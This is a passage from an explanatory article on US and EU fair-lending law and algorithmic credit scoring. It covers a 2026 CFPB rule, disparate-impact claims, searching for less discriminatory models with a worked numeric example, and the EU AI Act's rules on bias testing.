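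The CFPB has now barred for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. They can still use other protected characteristics, such as religion, but only with evidence that each borrower would otherwise be refused credit because of that characteristic. Evidence that the borrower would get worse terms isn't enough, according to the law firm WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments*. Applicants in L's middle band couldn't meet this condition, because the strict lender refuses them for their 50% risk, just as it refuses people in H with the same risk. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs in the second lawsuit, concludes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B* that for-profit lenders can practically no longer offer these programmes.

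The ban on using race and sex doesn't apply to non-profit lenders' programmes under Regulation B. A for-profit lender can still design a product for people with little credit history, whatever their group. Minority applicants more often have thin credit files, so such a product could help them disproportionately.

### What mortgage and state law add

The CFPB's rule doesn't change the Fair Housing Act, so mortgage applicants can still sue over disparate impact. Employees can too, because a president can't repeal a statute by executive order. But both groups can expect less help from federal agencies. The Federal Trade Commission, for instance, stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026 (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

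Outsiders will also have less evidence about small-business lending. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* describes another 2026 rule, which removed prices and reasons for refusal from the data that small-business lenders must report.

Some states are strengthening fair-lending protections as the federal government retreats. California's legislature passed a bill to increase enforcement in lending and housing (Place, 2026, *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*). New Jersey adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it, arguing that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

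That argument is strongest if separate cutoffs are the only way to reduce a gap. Often they aren't.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A lender can build many models from similar data, compare their accuracy and effects on each group, and choose one that is nearly as accurate as the best but has a smaller gap between groups. It then applies that model and a single cutoff to everyone. It needs data on group membership to compare the models, but not to decide on an application.

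The argument for searching is that equally accurate models can give very different results for the same person, as with the tumour models that Barreñada and colleagues compared. A lender that stops at the first good model may therefore be refusing people in L for no business reason.

Suppose the strict lender can afford one new type of record for all its applicants. Mortgage histories would raise the estimated chance of repaying to 90% for 100 people in H's middle band and lower it to 10% for another 100. Rent histories would do the same in L. Neither type of record would change the estimates for the other group.

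| | Mortgage histories | Rent histories |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid loans | 945 | 945 |
| Defaults | 105 | 105 |
| TPR in H | 71.25% | 63.75% |
| TPR in L | 15% | 30% |
| Ratio of selection rates | 0.11 | 0.24 |

If the records cost the same, this lender has no profit motive to prefer rent histories, even though one industry commenter told the CFPB that lenders already have every incentive to find creditworthy borrowers and drop unnecessary policies. The threat of a disparate-impact claim would give it a reason to prefer them.

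A lender can sometimes find a better alternative without new data. If a default costs as much as a repaid loan earns, the strict and lenient cutoffs are equally profitable, but switching to the lenient one raises the ratio of selection rates from 0.12 to 0.55.

Neither change produces equal error rates, and Camp's theorem implies that, where its assumptions hold, no search will find a calibrated score with one cutoff that does. The three-band score already makes full use of the lender's data, so most lenders could narrow the gap further only by losing money or buying more information. The old effects test depended on whether an alternative served the lender's needs "as well", but it didn't specify how much profit or accuracy a lender should give up. A lender that tries thousands of models will find some that look fairer by luck, so it should check its choice on new applicants.

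The search may carry some legal risk too. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for discarding a promotion exam after seeing that white firefighters had done better than black ones. But the Court accepted that an employer may consider race while designing a test to be fair to everyone. Choosing a model before using it looks more like designing a test than like throwing out its results. A challenger could still argue that a lender picked rent histories as a proxy for race, in order to favor one group. The lender's best answer would be that rent histories predict repayment and that it treats everyone with the same history alike.

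Lenders outside the mortgage market generally can't ask applicants their race, so to test their policies they have to estimate it from names and addresses. Several commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may keep doing this. The CFPB declined to add anything to the regulation, saying the guidance would be too detailed.

### The European Union

EU directives ban direct and indirect discrimination by race and sex, in jobs and in services such as credit. A lender can justify a cutoff with unequal effects if the cutoff is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The lender would struggle to prove that the cutoff is necessary if a less discriminatory model worked equally well.

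Separate cutoffs for each group face a stricter legal test. In 1995, the EU's Court of Justice rejected a German rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in public jobs where women were under-represented. Two years later, it accepted a similar preference that allowed exceptions for an individual man's circumstances. The lottery for the middle band is also used to select among people with equal scores, but its odds are fixed for each group regardless of individual circumstances, so it looks more like the rule the Court rejected.

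Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, systems that score people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants are high-risk. Their developers will have to examine training data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent them. The Act doesn't require them to equalize error rates, selection rates or any other measure. These duties were to start in August 2026, but a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, lenders and employers mainly have to follow the older equality and data-protection laws.

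To look for gaps in error rates between groups, a developer needs to know each person's group. EU data-protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if other data, such as synthetic or anonymized records, wouldn't be enough. Developers must limit access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. A developer could use this exception to compare models, but a lender would struggle to use it to set separate cutoffs for ethnic groups, because it would need each new applicant's ethnicity when deciding. These restrictions don't cover sex and age, so developers can test for gaps by sex or age under the ordinary data-protection rules.
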